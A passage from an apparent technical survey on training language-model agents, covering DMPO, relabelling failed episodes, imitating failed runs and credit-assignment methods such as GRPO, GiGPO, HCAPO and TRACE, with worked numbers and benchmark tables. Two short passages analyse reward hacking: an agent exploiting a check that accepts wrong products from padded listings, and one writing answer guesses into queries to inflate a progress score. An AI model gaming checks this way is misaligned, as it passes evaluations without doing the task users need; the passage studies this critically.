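Since the log ratio is a sum over turns, a long episode has more influence than a short one. Failed episodes are often long because the agent gets stuck and repeats itself. If a 4-turn success is paired with a 20-turn failure, DPO can widen the gap between them just by making each of the 20 turns slightly less likely.

Shi and colleagues designed direct multi-turn preference optimization (DMPO) to reduce this effect. DPO's derivation keeps the model's choice of action close to the reference in each state. DMPO's derivation instead keeps the overall mix of states and actions that the agent encounters close to the reference. This leaves an unknown constant at every turn, so episodes of different lengths contain different numbers of constants, which don't cancel. Dividing each episode's total by a discounted count of its turns makes them cancel. The resulting loss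 is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\phi(t,T_w)\,\rho_t^{w}-\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\phi(t,T_l)\,\rho_t^{l}\right)\right]$$

$$\phi(t,T)=\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

Here $w$ and $l$ mark the winner and the loser, $T_w$ and $T_l$ are their lengths, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that developers choose. With $\gamma=0.5$, the turns of a 4-turn episode get weights of 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07. These add up to 1.73, compared with 2.00 for a 20-turn episode. Under DPO the totals would be 4 and 20. The correction is weaker when $\gamma$ is close to 1, because the weights fall off slowly and a long episode again counts for much more than a short one.

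In one experiment, the team sorted failed ScienceWorld episodes into three groups by length and trained on equal numbers of pairs from each. The performance of agents trained with DPO fell rapidly as the failures got longer, while that of agents trained with DMPO stayed fairly steady. DMPO's benefits were smaller in the main tests. When the training data included failures full of repeated actions or meaningless text, DMPO raised the Llama-2 agent's WebShop score from 64.1 to 66.6, but its score on familiar ALFWorld tasks fell from 47.4 to 43.3.

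Removing those degenerate failures helped more than changing the loss. It raised the DMPO agent's score from 66.6 to 70.1 on WebShop and from 61.9 to 72.4 on familiar ScienceWorld tasks. On the cleaned WebShop data, ETO scored 69.8, almost the same as DMPO.

DMPO gives more weight to early turns whatever happened in them, so it still doesn't identify the turn that caused a failure. In the failed hair-treatment episode, the mistake came in the third and last turn, which would get a weight of only 0.14 with $\gamma=0.5$. Shi and colleagues found that a larger $\gamma$, which gives later turns more weight, worked better after they removed the degenerate failures.

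### When successful episodes become less probable

Rafailov and colleagues explain why DPO tends to make even the winners less probable when developers first fine-tune a model on them, as ETO does. For outputs drawn from the reference model, the average log ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]=-D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)\le 0$$

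where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models are and is zero only if they are identical. Suppose the reference chooses each of two actions half the time, and training changes the split to 90% and 10%. The log ratios are then $+0.59$ and $-1.61$, and their average under the reference is $-0.51$. Any change to the model makes this average negative.

Fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred responses makes them typical of its outputs. Their log ratios should then fall on average as DPO moves the model away from the reference. In the Reddit experiments, the log ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell when DPO followed such fine-tuning, although the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the log ratios of the preferred summaries stayed above zero.

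The lost probability has to go to other outputs, which may appear in neither episode. Some of these may be better than the successful episode, but the pair gives no evidence of that. For an agent, a small drop in probability at each turn can also add up to a much lower chance of completing a long sequence that works.

A common remedy is to add the imitation loss on the winner. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, used

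$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}},\qquad \alpha=1$$

The second term grows when the winner becomes less probable, so the model can no longer freely lower its total loss by making both episodes less probable. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B on ten kinds of text task, including twenty questions, Wordle and customer service. The model usually made 20 attempts at each task, and both episodes in every pair came from its own attempts. The winner was the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns, and the loser was a random attempt that failed or took much longer.

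Training first on 17,181 episodes by imitation and then on 5,260 pairs with the combined loss raised the average success rate by 47% in relative terms. Some of the skill carried over to new tasks. In one test, the agent had 20 tries to work out which of several options gave the highest reward, and its success rate rose from 42% to 62% after training only on the other nine kinds of task. These gains come from the whole procedure, so they don't show how much the extra term contributed. The term also strengthens every turn in the preferred episode, including the poor ones. Preferring the quickest success limits this problem by excluding many episodes with detours, but it can also favour a lucky guess over a careful check.

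### Keeping the useful parts of failures

Failed episodes can contain actions worth imitating. Lan and colleagues looked for such actions in the failures of GPT-4, which solved only about 35% of their WebShop training tasks. When the first page of results contained nothing suitable, GPT-4 often clicked "Next", while the smaller agent bought an unsuitable item from that page. If GPT-4 later failed for another reason, ordinary rejection sampling would discard the whole episode.

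Their method resets the shop to as many as five evenly spaced points in each expert episode and lets the agent continue from there. If the agent fails from the start but succeeds from a later point, the expert's actions up to that point were probably useful, and the agent trains on them along with its own successful ending. If it succeeds from one point but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. The agent then trains only on a successful recovery from the second point, if it has found one. In one failed episode, GPT-3.5 opened the page for a table lamp when the customer wanted a wall lamp, noticed the error and went back to the search page. The method can train the agent to go back in that situation without training it to open the wrong lamp's page.

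| Training data | WebShop (larger set) | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| All expert episodes, including failures | 37.2% | 53.0% |
| Successful expert episodes | 46.4% | 61.0% |
| The same, plus the agent's own successes (six attempts per task) | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Successes plus useful parts of expert failures | 58.4% | 68.5% |

The last two rows used the same number of attempts per task, so the extra gain doesn't come simply from more exploration. But the method judges each point from a single attempt. Suppose the expert's actions between two successive points make no difference, and the agent has a 40% chance of success from either point. It will still fail from the first and succeed from the second 24% of the time ($0.6\times0.4$), so the method keeps some actions only by luck. The method also needs an environment that developers can restore to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulated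 shop but often impossible on a live website.

### Changing the goal to fit the episode

An agent that fails at one task may have done another correctly. In Ding's example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the customer's price limit. The comparison is sound and would be a good answer to a request without that limit. AgentHER rewrites the instruction to fit what the agent achieved and leaves the episode unchanged. It adapts hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement learning method that replaces the intended goal with the one the agent reached.

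In AgentHER, one language model discards episodes with serious reasoning errors, lists what the agent achieved in the rest and writes a new instruction for each. A different model then checks whether the episode carries out that instruction. Of 3,000 failed WebArena episodes, 2,144 passed. Human reviewers judged 97.1% of a sample of the accepted pairs of instructions and episodes to be valid. Model judges that rated WebArena episodes against their original instructions were much less reliable. Much of the difference is probably because AgentHER's task is easier, since its model can choose a goal that the record clearly supports.

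With the Qwen2.5-7B model, Ding measured the following success rates on 200 WebArena tasks that were not in the training data.

| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Failures with random instructions | 20.4% |
| Failures with matching new instructions (AgentHER) | 26.5% |

AgentHER beat training on successes by 8.7 points, but pairing episodes with random instructions still gave a gain of 2.6 points. Nearly a third of AgentHER's gain therefore doesn't depend on matching the instruction to the episode, and may come from extra practice at operating websites. The rest is good evidence that relabelling helps. Two further rounds of collecting and relabelling raised the success rate to 27.9% and then 28.2%, so it levelled off over the rounds tested rather than falling as ETO's had.

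AgentHER also includes a DPO step that compares the same episode under its new instruction and its original one. This step added 2.5 points. The usual derivation of DPO doesn't quite cover it, because the term that depends on the instruction cancels only when both sides of a pair share the same instruction. A broader limitation is that relabelling removes the requirement the agent missed, so the supplier episode can teach an agent to compare prices but not to respect a price limit.

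### Imitating failed runs

Failed runs can even be useful to imitate unedited. To test this, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into tasks that an agent solves by typing commands (*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*). They fine-tuned smaller "student" models on runs by stronger "teachers" and tested the students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

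| Training runs | Qwen3-8B student | Qwen3-32B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 8,100 passed runs by Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.6% | 15.4% |
| 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| 1,700 passed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2, without error messages | 7.9% | 19.1% |
| 8,100 passed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter student learned slightly more from 2,500 failures by DeepSeek than from 8,100 successes by Claude, but this comparison changes the teacher as well as the outcome, and DeepSeek was the better teacher. DeepSeek's passed runs brought the same student to 20.6%, and even a set of 1,700 passed runs, fewer than the failures, brought it to 19.1%. Failed runs therefore helped the larger student considerably, but there is no sign that they were as good as successful runs by the same teacher. The smaller student gained only one point from failed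 runs.

Yang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's advantage to how often it inspects files before changing them. About 14% of the actions in its failed runs followed a look at the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5% in Claude's passed runs. When the team told Claude to inspect first, Claude's figure rose to 6.6%, and the larger student trained on the new runs scored 19.5% instead of 15.4%. This is better evidence for their explanation than the comparison between teachers, because the teacher and tasks stayed the same.

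Imitating failures seems to help most when a model has little other training. Ding's base model improved from 8.2% to 13.9% after training on unchanged failed runs. But when Lan and colleagues added failed expert episodes to the successful ones, the WebShop success rate fell from 46.4% to 37.2%. A failed run can show a weak model how to inspect files or operate a website, but it also contains the mistakes that made it fail. If developers used DeepSeek's failed runs as the rejected examples in ETO-style pairs, training would make the careful inspections less likely along with the mistakes, unless the preferred runs contained similar inspections.

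## Working out which turns earned the outcome

To reinforce the careful inspections in a failed run without also reinforcing its mistakes, developers have to estimate how much each turn changed the chance of success. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, and it gets harder as episodes get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on the subject and puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one SWE-bench set-up, agents averaged about 64 turns per episode and received a single reward for the whole episode.

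### Value and advantage

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the average reward that the current model goes on to earn from state $s$. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the average reward when the model takes action $a$ in that state and then carries on as usual. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$\text{Adv}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here $V$ stands for the reward under the current model, so it changes as the model learns. In the DPO derivation, it stood for the reward under the best possible policy.

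Suppose a shopping agent is looking at a page of search results. It can open a product page and check the details (action A), which leads to success 80% of the time. Or it can buy the first hit unseen (action B), which leads to success 30% of the time. At present it picks A in only 10% of attempts. On average, 1,000 attempts would turn out like this:

| Action | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
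| A: check the product page | 80 | 20 |
| B: buy the first hit | 270 | 630 |

The state's value is 0.35, because 350 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. A's advantage is therefore +0.45 and B's is −0.05. Yet 77% of the successes used B, because the agent nearly always picks B. B's weakness shows only when the successes are compared with the failures, 97% of which used B.

A model that copied the 350 successes exactly would pick A 23% of the time instead of 10%, and its success rate would rise from 35% to 41%, but it would still buy blind in 77% of attempts. Each further round of fresh attempts and filtering multiplies the odds of A over B by 0.8/0.3, so A's share would reach 85% after four rounds in total.

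If developers pair random successes with random failures, about 22% of the pairs favour A over B and 2% favour B over A. In the other 75%, both attempts made the same choice at this turn, so DPO trains the model on their other differences, which may be irrelevant. The pairs that differ at this turn favour A by nine to one, so the model should correctly learn to prefer A if there are enough of them.

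Now suppose the agent can also buy the wrong product from a padded listing, and the check accepts it 95% of the time. If the agent does this in 1% of attempts, in place of B, the exploit has an advantage of about +0.59, compared with +0.44 for checking the page. Measured by real success, the exploit's advantage would be about −0.35. Correct credit assignment ranks the exploit first because credit is based on the chance of passing the check. A more precise method could make the agent learn the exploit faster by singling out the turn that leads to the pass.

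### Skill and luck

A single episode is not enough to measure an action's advantage, because the episode's reward is either 0 or 1. Subtracting the state's value gives +0.65 for any success and −0.35 for any failure, whichever action the agent took. For B these signals average to the correct −0.05, but three in ten blind purchases get +0.65. Even if the state's value were known exactly, it would take roughly 340 blind purchases for the average to lie two standard errors below zero.

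Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, illustrate the problem with two people who buy lottery tickets. One wins, but both made equally good choices. The pair treat the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature", whose moves have advantages too. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, an episode's total reward $R$ is

$$R=V(s_0)+\underbrace{\sum_t \text{Adv}(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{skill}}+\underbrace{\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

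The luck term has the same form as the one that DPO leaves out. If everything after the agent's choice depends on the shop, a successful blind purchase breaks down as $1=0.35-0.05+0.70$. The action was slightly worse than usual, and luck added 0.70. A careful check that ends in failure breaks down as $0=0.35+0.45-0.80$. The action was much better than usual, but bad luck subtracted 0.80. An outcome label therefore rewards the blind purchase and punishes the careful check.

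Information that only becomes available later can remove some of the luck from credit assignment. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, a new football player who makes mistakes but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be very good. Ordinary training would reinforce everything Alice did. But Megan's skill didn't depend on Alice's play, so it can fairly be used afterwards to estimate how often the team would have won anyway. A team with Megan almost always wins, so Alice's actions should get almost no credit.

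The method replaces the usual signal $R-V(s)$ with $R-V(s,\Phi)$, where $\Phi$ is information from later in the episode. Mesnard and colleagues prove that this doesn't bias learning if $\Phi$ is independent of the agent's action, given the state, and that the new signal varies no more than the old one.

Suppose B succeeds exactly when the shop lists the right product first, which it does 30% of the time, while A succeeds 80% of the time either way. The agent's average success rate is $0.1\times0.8+0.9\times1=0.98$ when the right product is listed first and 0.08 when it isn't. A lucky blind purchase then earns only $1-0.98=0.02$, and an unlucky one earns −0.08. The average signal for B is still −0.05, but it varies a tenth as much as before.

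The independence condition is easy to break. If $\Phi$ included the final result, $V(s,\Phi)$ would equal the reward and no action would get any credit. Developers therefore need to know which later facts the agent didn't influence, or train a model to find them.

Even a perfectly measured advantage can undervalue a promising first step. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) built a small decision problem with two branches. The agent's last action determines the reward on the first branch, and a coin toss determines it on the second. An agent that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch, so neither choice has any advantage. But only on the first branch could the agent learn to succeed every time. Similarly, opening a product page may have little advantage for an agent that can't yet interpret what it finds there. The paper's method instead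 replays an episode with different subsets of its actions replaced, and averages each action's effect. This gives more credit to choosing the first branch, but the method was tested only in small artificial environments.

### Why copying lucky episodes can fail

Luck also limits what a model can learn by imitating a fixed collection of episodes. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies models that learn which actions past episodes took before reaching a given reward. Users then ask these models for a high reward. In the paper's gambling example, an agent collects data by choosing at random among three actions. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. The third is a gamble with different payouts.

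Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third took the gamble and won. A model that imitates these episodes gambles a third of the time, so its average reward is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5)\approx-0.17$$

It could have earned 1 every time. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. The filter discarded every losing bet, so this gamble always succeeds in the data that remains.

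Paster and colleagues prove a general condition. Let $z$ be the result used to select episodes. Even with unlimited data, imitation reliably achieves $z$ only if

$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1})=p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\ldots,a_{t-1},z)$$

This means selecting on $z$ must not change how the environment appears to respond to the agent's actions. Selecting successful purchases violates this condition. If blind buying works only when the right product comes first, that product comes first in 30% of all blind purchases but in 100% of the successful ones.

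One proposed remedy, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the environment's random responses. It then labels each episode with its group's average reward instead of its own. This raised the best average reward from −0.02 to 1 in the gambling task and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where 1 is the maximum in both.

The problem is milder when rewards record only success or failure. At a single decision, copying successes exactly can't lower the success rate. It raised the shopping agent's rate from 35% to 41%, still far below the 80% the agent would reach by always checking.

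### What restored states and text logs can settle

Credit depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, which an ordinary log doesn't record. Zhang gives two results on when data can supply the answer. In the first, developers return to the exact state before a turn, take the original action $a$ in one branch and an alternative $a'$ in another, and play both to the end. The quantity they want is

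$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau^{a})-R(\tau^{a'})\,\big|\,\text{same restored state}\big]$$

where $\tau^{a}$ is the episode that follows $a$, and the alternative $a'$ comes from a distribution that the developers choose. If both branches use the same model to continue, the same check and the same treatment of randomness, the average observed difference is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta$. Such branch rollouts can also supply preference pairs for training.

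An action's estimated effect depends on what it is compared with. Comparing A with B in the shop gives $0.8-0.3=+0.50$, whereas comparing A with the agent's usual mix of actions gives A's advantage, +0.45. The comparison also requires restoring the environment itself, because feeding the same text back to the model doesn't empty a shopping cart or undo a change to a database. Zhang recommends repeating identical branches to measure how much their results vary.

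The second result shows that a text log alone may not even settle whether an action helped or hurt. Let $Z$ be a hidden fact that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The logged text before the action is always the same, the agent's action always equals $Z$, and the reward is always 1. This could happen if the agent saw a screenshot that the log left out. Two different worlds would produce exactly this log:

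| Hidden fact and action | Reward in world 1 | Reward in world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $Z=0$, action 0 (in the log) | 1 | 1 |
| $Z=0$, action 1 (never happens) | 1 | 0 |
| $Z=1$, action 1 (in the log) | 1 | 1 |
| $Z=1$, action 0 (never happens) | 0 | 1 |
| Average effect of action 1 compared with action 0 | +1/2 | −1/2 |

In world 1, action 1 always works and action 0 works half the time. In world 2, action 0 always works and action 1 works half the time. The two logs are identical, so no method that uses only the text, actions and rewards can tell the worlds apart, however many episodes it has.

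Online RL can avoid this trap because developers control the model. A language model samples its action from its input alone, so if the log contains the full input, nothing unrecorded can have influenced the choice. Comparing different actions from the same input is then like a randomised experiment. But after the first turn, the same full input rarely comes up twice.

### One score for the whole episode

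Most online RL methods skip the restoring and estimate credit from the attempts they have already collected. The simplest is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) first appeared in work on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model. The model attempts the same task several times, often eight, and every turn of attempt $i$ gets the credit

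$$\text{Adv}_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then raises or lowers the probability of the attempt's tokens in proportion to this number, with a cap on how far one batch can move the model. The main cost is the repeated attempts. GRPO doesn't need a critic, the second network that older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train to estimate $V$.

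If four of eight attempts succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1. If only one succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If all eight have the same result, they provide no training signal. Rare successes are therefore reinforced most strongly, even though on the hardest tasks they are the most likely to be false passes.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in applying GRPO to agents. GRPO gives decisive and irrelevant turns the same credit, and it compares every turn with the average result from the start of the task, even when the agent is already close to success or has almost no chance left. GRPO relies on these errors averaging out over many attempts, which becomes less plausible as episodes get longer and more turns share each reward.

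### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) introduced a method known as GiGPO, which addresses the second fault. It looks for moments when several attempts at the same task reached an identical state, such as the same page of search results, and compares what happened afterwards. *State2State* (2026) gives the combined credit as

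$$\text{Adv}(a_t)=\text{Adv}^{E}+\omega\,\text{Adv}^{S}(a_t)$$

Here $\text{Adv}^{E}$ is GRPO's score for the whole episode, and $\omega$ is the weight of the step score $\text{Adv}^{S}$. The step score applies the GRPO formula to the attempts that share the state and discounts rewards that arrive later. GiGPO needs only a search for matching states, with no extra attempts or model.

Suppose five attempts reach the same results page. Two check a product and succeed. The other three buy the first hit without checking, and one of them succeeds. If discounting makes no difference, each success gets a step score of +0.82 and each failure −1.22. Checking averages +0.82 and blind buying −0.54, so the ranking is right, but the lucky blind purchase gets the same credit as the two careful ones. GiGPO improves the comparison by using actions taken from the same page, but it still scores each action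 by a single outcome.

It also assumes that attempts showing the same current state are in the same situation. He, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* that such attempts often have different histories, which biases the comparison. One agent may be seeing a results page for the first time, while another has returned to it after rejecting several products. When the team compared only turns with identical histories, few turns qualified and the groups were too small for stable training. Fan and Liu (2026) describe the same trade-off in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

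HGPO, a compromise by He and colleagues, places each turn in several nested groups. The first group contains turns with the same current state, the next keeps only those that also have the same previous state, and so on. HGPO then averages the turn's scores across these groups, giving more weight to groups that share a longer history.

### Scoring turns in hindsight

Tan and colleagues instead ask how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known. The idea rests on Bayes' rule:

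$$Q(s,a)=V(s)\,\frac{P(a\mid s,\text{success})}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

In the shop, A makes up 22.9% of successes but only 10% of choices, a ratio of 2.29. Multiplying this ratio by the state's value of 0.35 gives 0.80, which is A's success rate. For B, the ratio is 0.857 and the result is 0.30. If developers knew these ratios, they could recover every action's value.

Their method, HCAPO, estimates them with the agent's own model. It puts the successful final state into the prompt and measures how probable the model then finds each action that the agent took. Let $h_t$ be this probability for turn $t$, averaged over the action's tokens. The estimated ratio is

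$$\rho_t=\frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}h_k}$$

within set limits. HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the episode's discounted reward, normalises the result across the group and adds it to GRPO's score. The scoring takes only 8.3% of training time because the model reads existing text and doesn't generate any.

Under Bayes' rule, the estimate's denominator should be the probability of the same action before the outcome was known. HCAPO instead uses the average hindsight score of all the turns in the episode, so a routine click that is easy to predict could score above a decisive but unusual choice. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that small models may judge poorly, and that prompts containing the outcome differ from what the agent normally sees.

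HCAPO also has limited ability to separate good turns from bad ones. When failure earns a reward of 0, every turn in a failed episode gets a hindsight value of zero, so a sound search scores no higher than a poor one. In successful episodes, the method removes any negative hindsight score, so a poor turn still gets GRPO's positive credit.

### Choosing between coarse and fine credit

GiGPO adds its two scores in the same proportion at every turn. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which varies the proportion according to how surprising the model's output was. Let $H_t$ be the average negative log probability of the tokens in turn $t$, which is high when the model wrote something it considered unlikely. Then

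$$c_t=\frac{H_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k H_k},\qquad \lambda_t=\min\{0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1\}$$

$$\text{Adv}_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\text{Adv}^{E}_t+\lambda_t\,\text{Adv}^{S}_t$$

A turn of average surprise gets 75% of its credit from the comparison at the same state, and a turn twice as surprising gets all of its credit from that comparison. Training already produces the probabilities, so the calculation adds only 0.09 seconds to an iteration of about 372 seconds.

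To examine the assumption that surprising turns are the ones where the choice matters, the GACA team sampled 32 new outputs at each of 64 states from 32 household tasks. Two outputs led to different actions more often at the more surprising states (17.9% of the time) than at the less surprising ones (10.4%). The experiment didn't measure whether those different actions led to different outcomes, which is what matters for credit assignment.

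On ALFWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeded in 96.9% of tasks with GACA and 93.1% with the best fixed mixture. When the team shuffled the surprise scores among the turns of each episode, success fell to 88.5%. This drop is the best evidence that it matters which turns get which weights. But the fixed mixture closest to GACA's average weight reached 92.4%, and shuffled weights should behave much like that mixture with added noise. The 3.9-point gap between them may partly reflect variation between training runs. The team didn't measure that variation, because each result comes from one trained model.

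### Results on short tasks

These methods share two main tests, ALFWorld and WebShop. ALFWorld episodes could last up to 50 steps. WebShop episodes could last up to 15 steps in most of the experiments and 30 in the updated set-up below, but in Tan and colleagues' runs they averaged about 8 with GRPO and 6 with HCAPO. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
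| Before training | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| PPO, with a critic | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, original set-up | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |
| GiGPO, updated set-up | 95.6% | 77.8% |
| HGPO, updated set-up | 96.0% | 79.3% |
| GACA | 98.2% | 83.6% |

Comparing turns at the same state clearly helps. GiGPO leads GRPO by 13 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop, far more than the usual variation between seeds. The ranking of the later methods is much less certain. GiGPO's own ALFWorld score rose by almost five points when He and colleagues ran it in newer software with a four-step memory, although its credit rule stayed the same. When both methods ran in that set-up, HGPO led GiGPO by only 0.3 points on ALFWorld and 1.5 on WebShop.

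HCAPO scores much higher than GRPO but almost the same as GiGPO. Tan and colleagues copied the competing scores from earlier papers. An optional step that spreads credit over neighbouring turns raised HCAPO's ALFWorld score to 96.9%. GACA's scores come from the best checkpoint of a longer run. Its 1.5-billion-parameter version had an ALFWorld success rate of 92.2% after 150 updates, which peaked at 96.9% after 275.

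### Progress towards a known answer

Research tasks on the web are longer, and two agents rarely see exactly the same sequence of pages. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measure progress in a way that doesn't need repeated states. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the episode so far, and the method records how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let $\bar\ell_k$ be the average log probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, and let $d_k=-\bar\ell_k+0.1$ be the remaining gap. The credit for the next call is

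$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose a search narrows the gap from 5.0 to 2.5, a repeated search changes nothing, and opening a document narrows it to 0.5. The three calls get credits of 0.69, 0 and 1.61. These add up to $\log(5.0/0.5)=2.30$, and the agent could not raise this total by adding more useless calls.

A search often helps only if the agent then opens one of the results. TRACE therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, and adds this average to GRPO's score at a weight of 0.2. Looking further ahead can reduce accuracy. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that agents answer from a fixed collection of documents, accuracy was 30.0% without the progress credit, 35.6% at the best setting, and 28.9% with the longest look-ahead tested.

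TRACE requires one extra pass of the frozen model over each episode. It also needs a short, known answer. Tao and colleagues doubt that the probability of one correct output would measure progress well for a code change across many files. The credit also doesn't separate skill from luck, because a poor query that happens to return the right document gets full credit. An agent might learn to write guesses into its queries, since mentioning the right answer would make that answer easier for the frozen model to predict.

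Tao and colleagues trained agents on episodes of up to 60 tool calls. Their comparison and a newer one in *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) suggest that GiGPO's success on short tasks doesn't reliably carry over to longer ones.

| Test and model | GRPO | GiGPO | The team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-4B | 30.0% | 27.7% | 35.6% |
| Tao and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-30B | 36.4% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
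| Yin and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 26.1% | 40.6% |
| Yin and colleagues, BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | 33.3% | 38.2% | 47.0% |
| Yin and colleagues, GAIA, Gemma4-E4B | 34.3% | 13.3% | 39.2% |

GiGPO beat GRPO in only one of the five comparisons. Some of the gaps are small and could be noise, because Tao and colleagues ran each controlled experiment once and Yin and colleagues' version of BrowseComp-Plus has only 83 test questions. The gap on GAIA is too large to dismiss as noise. GiGPO may do worse because it discounts later rewards and so favours quick answers. The 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 6.7 turns with GiGPO and 10.8 with GRPO, and after GiGPO training it never opened a document that the benchmark marks as relevant.

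In Yin and colleagues' method, the agent summarises its work as it goes and cites the turns it considers important. These citations are then compared across attempts. A turn gets extra credit if it is cited in at least two successful attempts and no failed ones, and a larger penalty if it is cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones. A turn cited in both kinds of attempt gets no adjustment.

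The summaries also help the agent work for longer, about 39 turns on average, so the method's lead over GRPO isn't all due to better credit. With the 32-billion-parameter model, a version that writes summaries but gives every turn the same credit scored 36.9%, compared with 47.0% for the full method, so the citations and comparisons add about ten points. Removing the larger penalty for turns cited only in failed attempts lowered accuracy to 34.9%, slightly below the equal-credit version.

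## Building preference pairs at single turns

Online RL methods such as GiGPO estimate a turn's credit from whatever attempts are available. Developers can instead construct the comparison they need by choosing one point in an episode, pairing the history up to that point with two different next actions, and training the model to prefer the better action.

In the hair-treatment task, the shared history $s$ could end on the product page. The preferred action $a^+$ clicks "3pcs", and the rejected action $a^-$ buys at once. The DPO loss then covers only these two actions given $s$, so training neither rewards nor penalises the search and the click that led to the page. A pair built at the turn that matters always contrasts two choices, whereas two whole episodes often contain the same choice at that turn.

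Sharing a history also simplifies the comparison. For an ideally trained model, $\beta$ times an action's log ratio is its advantage under the best policy, $Q(s,a)-V(s)$. Both actions have the same history and therefore the same $V(s)$, which cancels and leaves $Q(s,a^+)-Q(s,a^-)$. Finding out which action has the higher value is the hard part. Developers have used an expert's choice, a model's score, repeated sampling, tree search and completed branch rollouts to do this.

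### An expert's choice or a model's score

The simplest way to choose the preferred action in a pair is to use the expert's. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) first fine-tunes a model on expert episodes, then has it write four possible actions at each expert turn. The method drops any that match the expert's decision (the same tool with the same arguments) and uses the most probable of the rest as the rejected action. The environment never executes the model's actions, so developers don't have to restore its state.

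The method keeps an imitation loss alongside DPO. It also rewrites each pair in several formats, for example by renaming the tools, which makes it harder for the model to lower its loss by learning a format instead of a decision. The table gives success rates for a 9-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a test of tool calls, and on the retail tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench.

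| Training | StableToolBench | τ-bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 78.5% | 21.7% |
| Imitation with varied formats | 92.2% | 23.8% |
| ETO | 92.5% | 20.9% |
| GRPO | 88.6% | 40.0% |
| Agentic-DPO | 94.1% | 41.4% |

On StableToolBench, varying the formats accounts for most of the gain over imitation. On τ-bench, varying the formats adds only two points, while the contrast with the model's own mistakes adds nearly 18. GRPO does about as well on τ-bench, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an imitation step, versus 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO.

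Chen and Yuille also show how close the contrast is to imitation at first. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions. If the rejected action is a random sample from the starting model, the average gradients with respect to the model's raw action scores are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}}-q),\qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=\pi_{\text{ref}}-q$$

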